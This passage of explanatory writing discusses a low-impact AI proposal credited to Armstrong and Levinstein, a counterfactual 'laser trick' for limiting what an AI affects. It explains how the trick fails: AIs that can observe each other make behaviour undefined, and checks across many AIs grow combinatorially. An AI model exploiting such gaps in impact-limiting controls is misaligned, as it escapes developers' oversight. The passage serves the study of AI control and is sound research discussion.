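The laser trick also requires that neither AI can find out about the other. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that if two robots could see each other, each would have to act as if the other were off while watching it move, and their behaviour would become undefined. Companies follow their rivals closely, so a developer could assume this in a calculation but could hardly believe it.

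They call the proposal "a patch for a particular issue" and would prefer a proof that no other problems remain. They note that people who keep patching an idea stop when they run out of objections, which may happen before the idea is safe.

Using the larger of the two scores would catch both kinds of case in the table. With more AIs, though, the calculation has to cover every combination of the others being on or off, because a dangerous effect might need exactly three of them. An AI with ten others around it would require 1,024 comparisons, and the developer would have to know that all ten exist.
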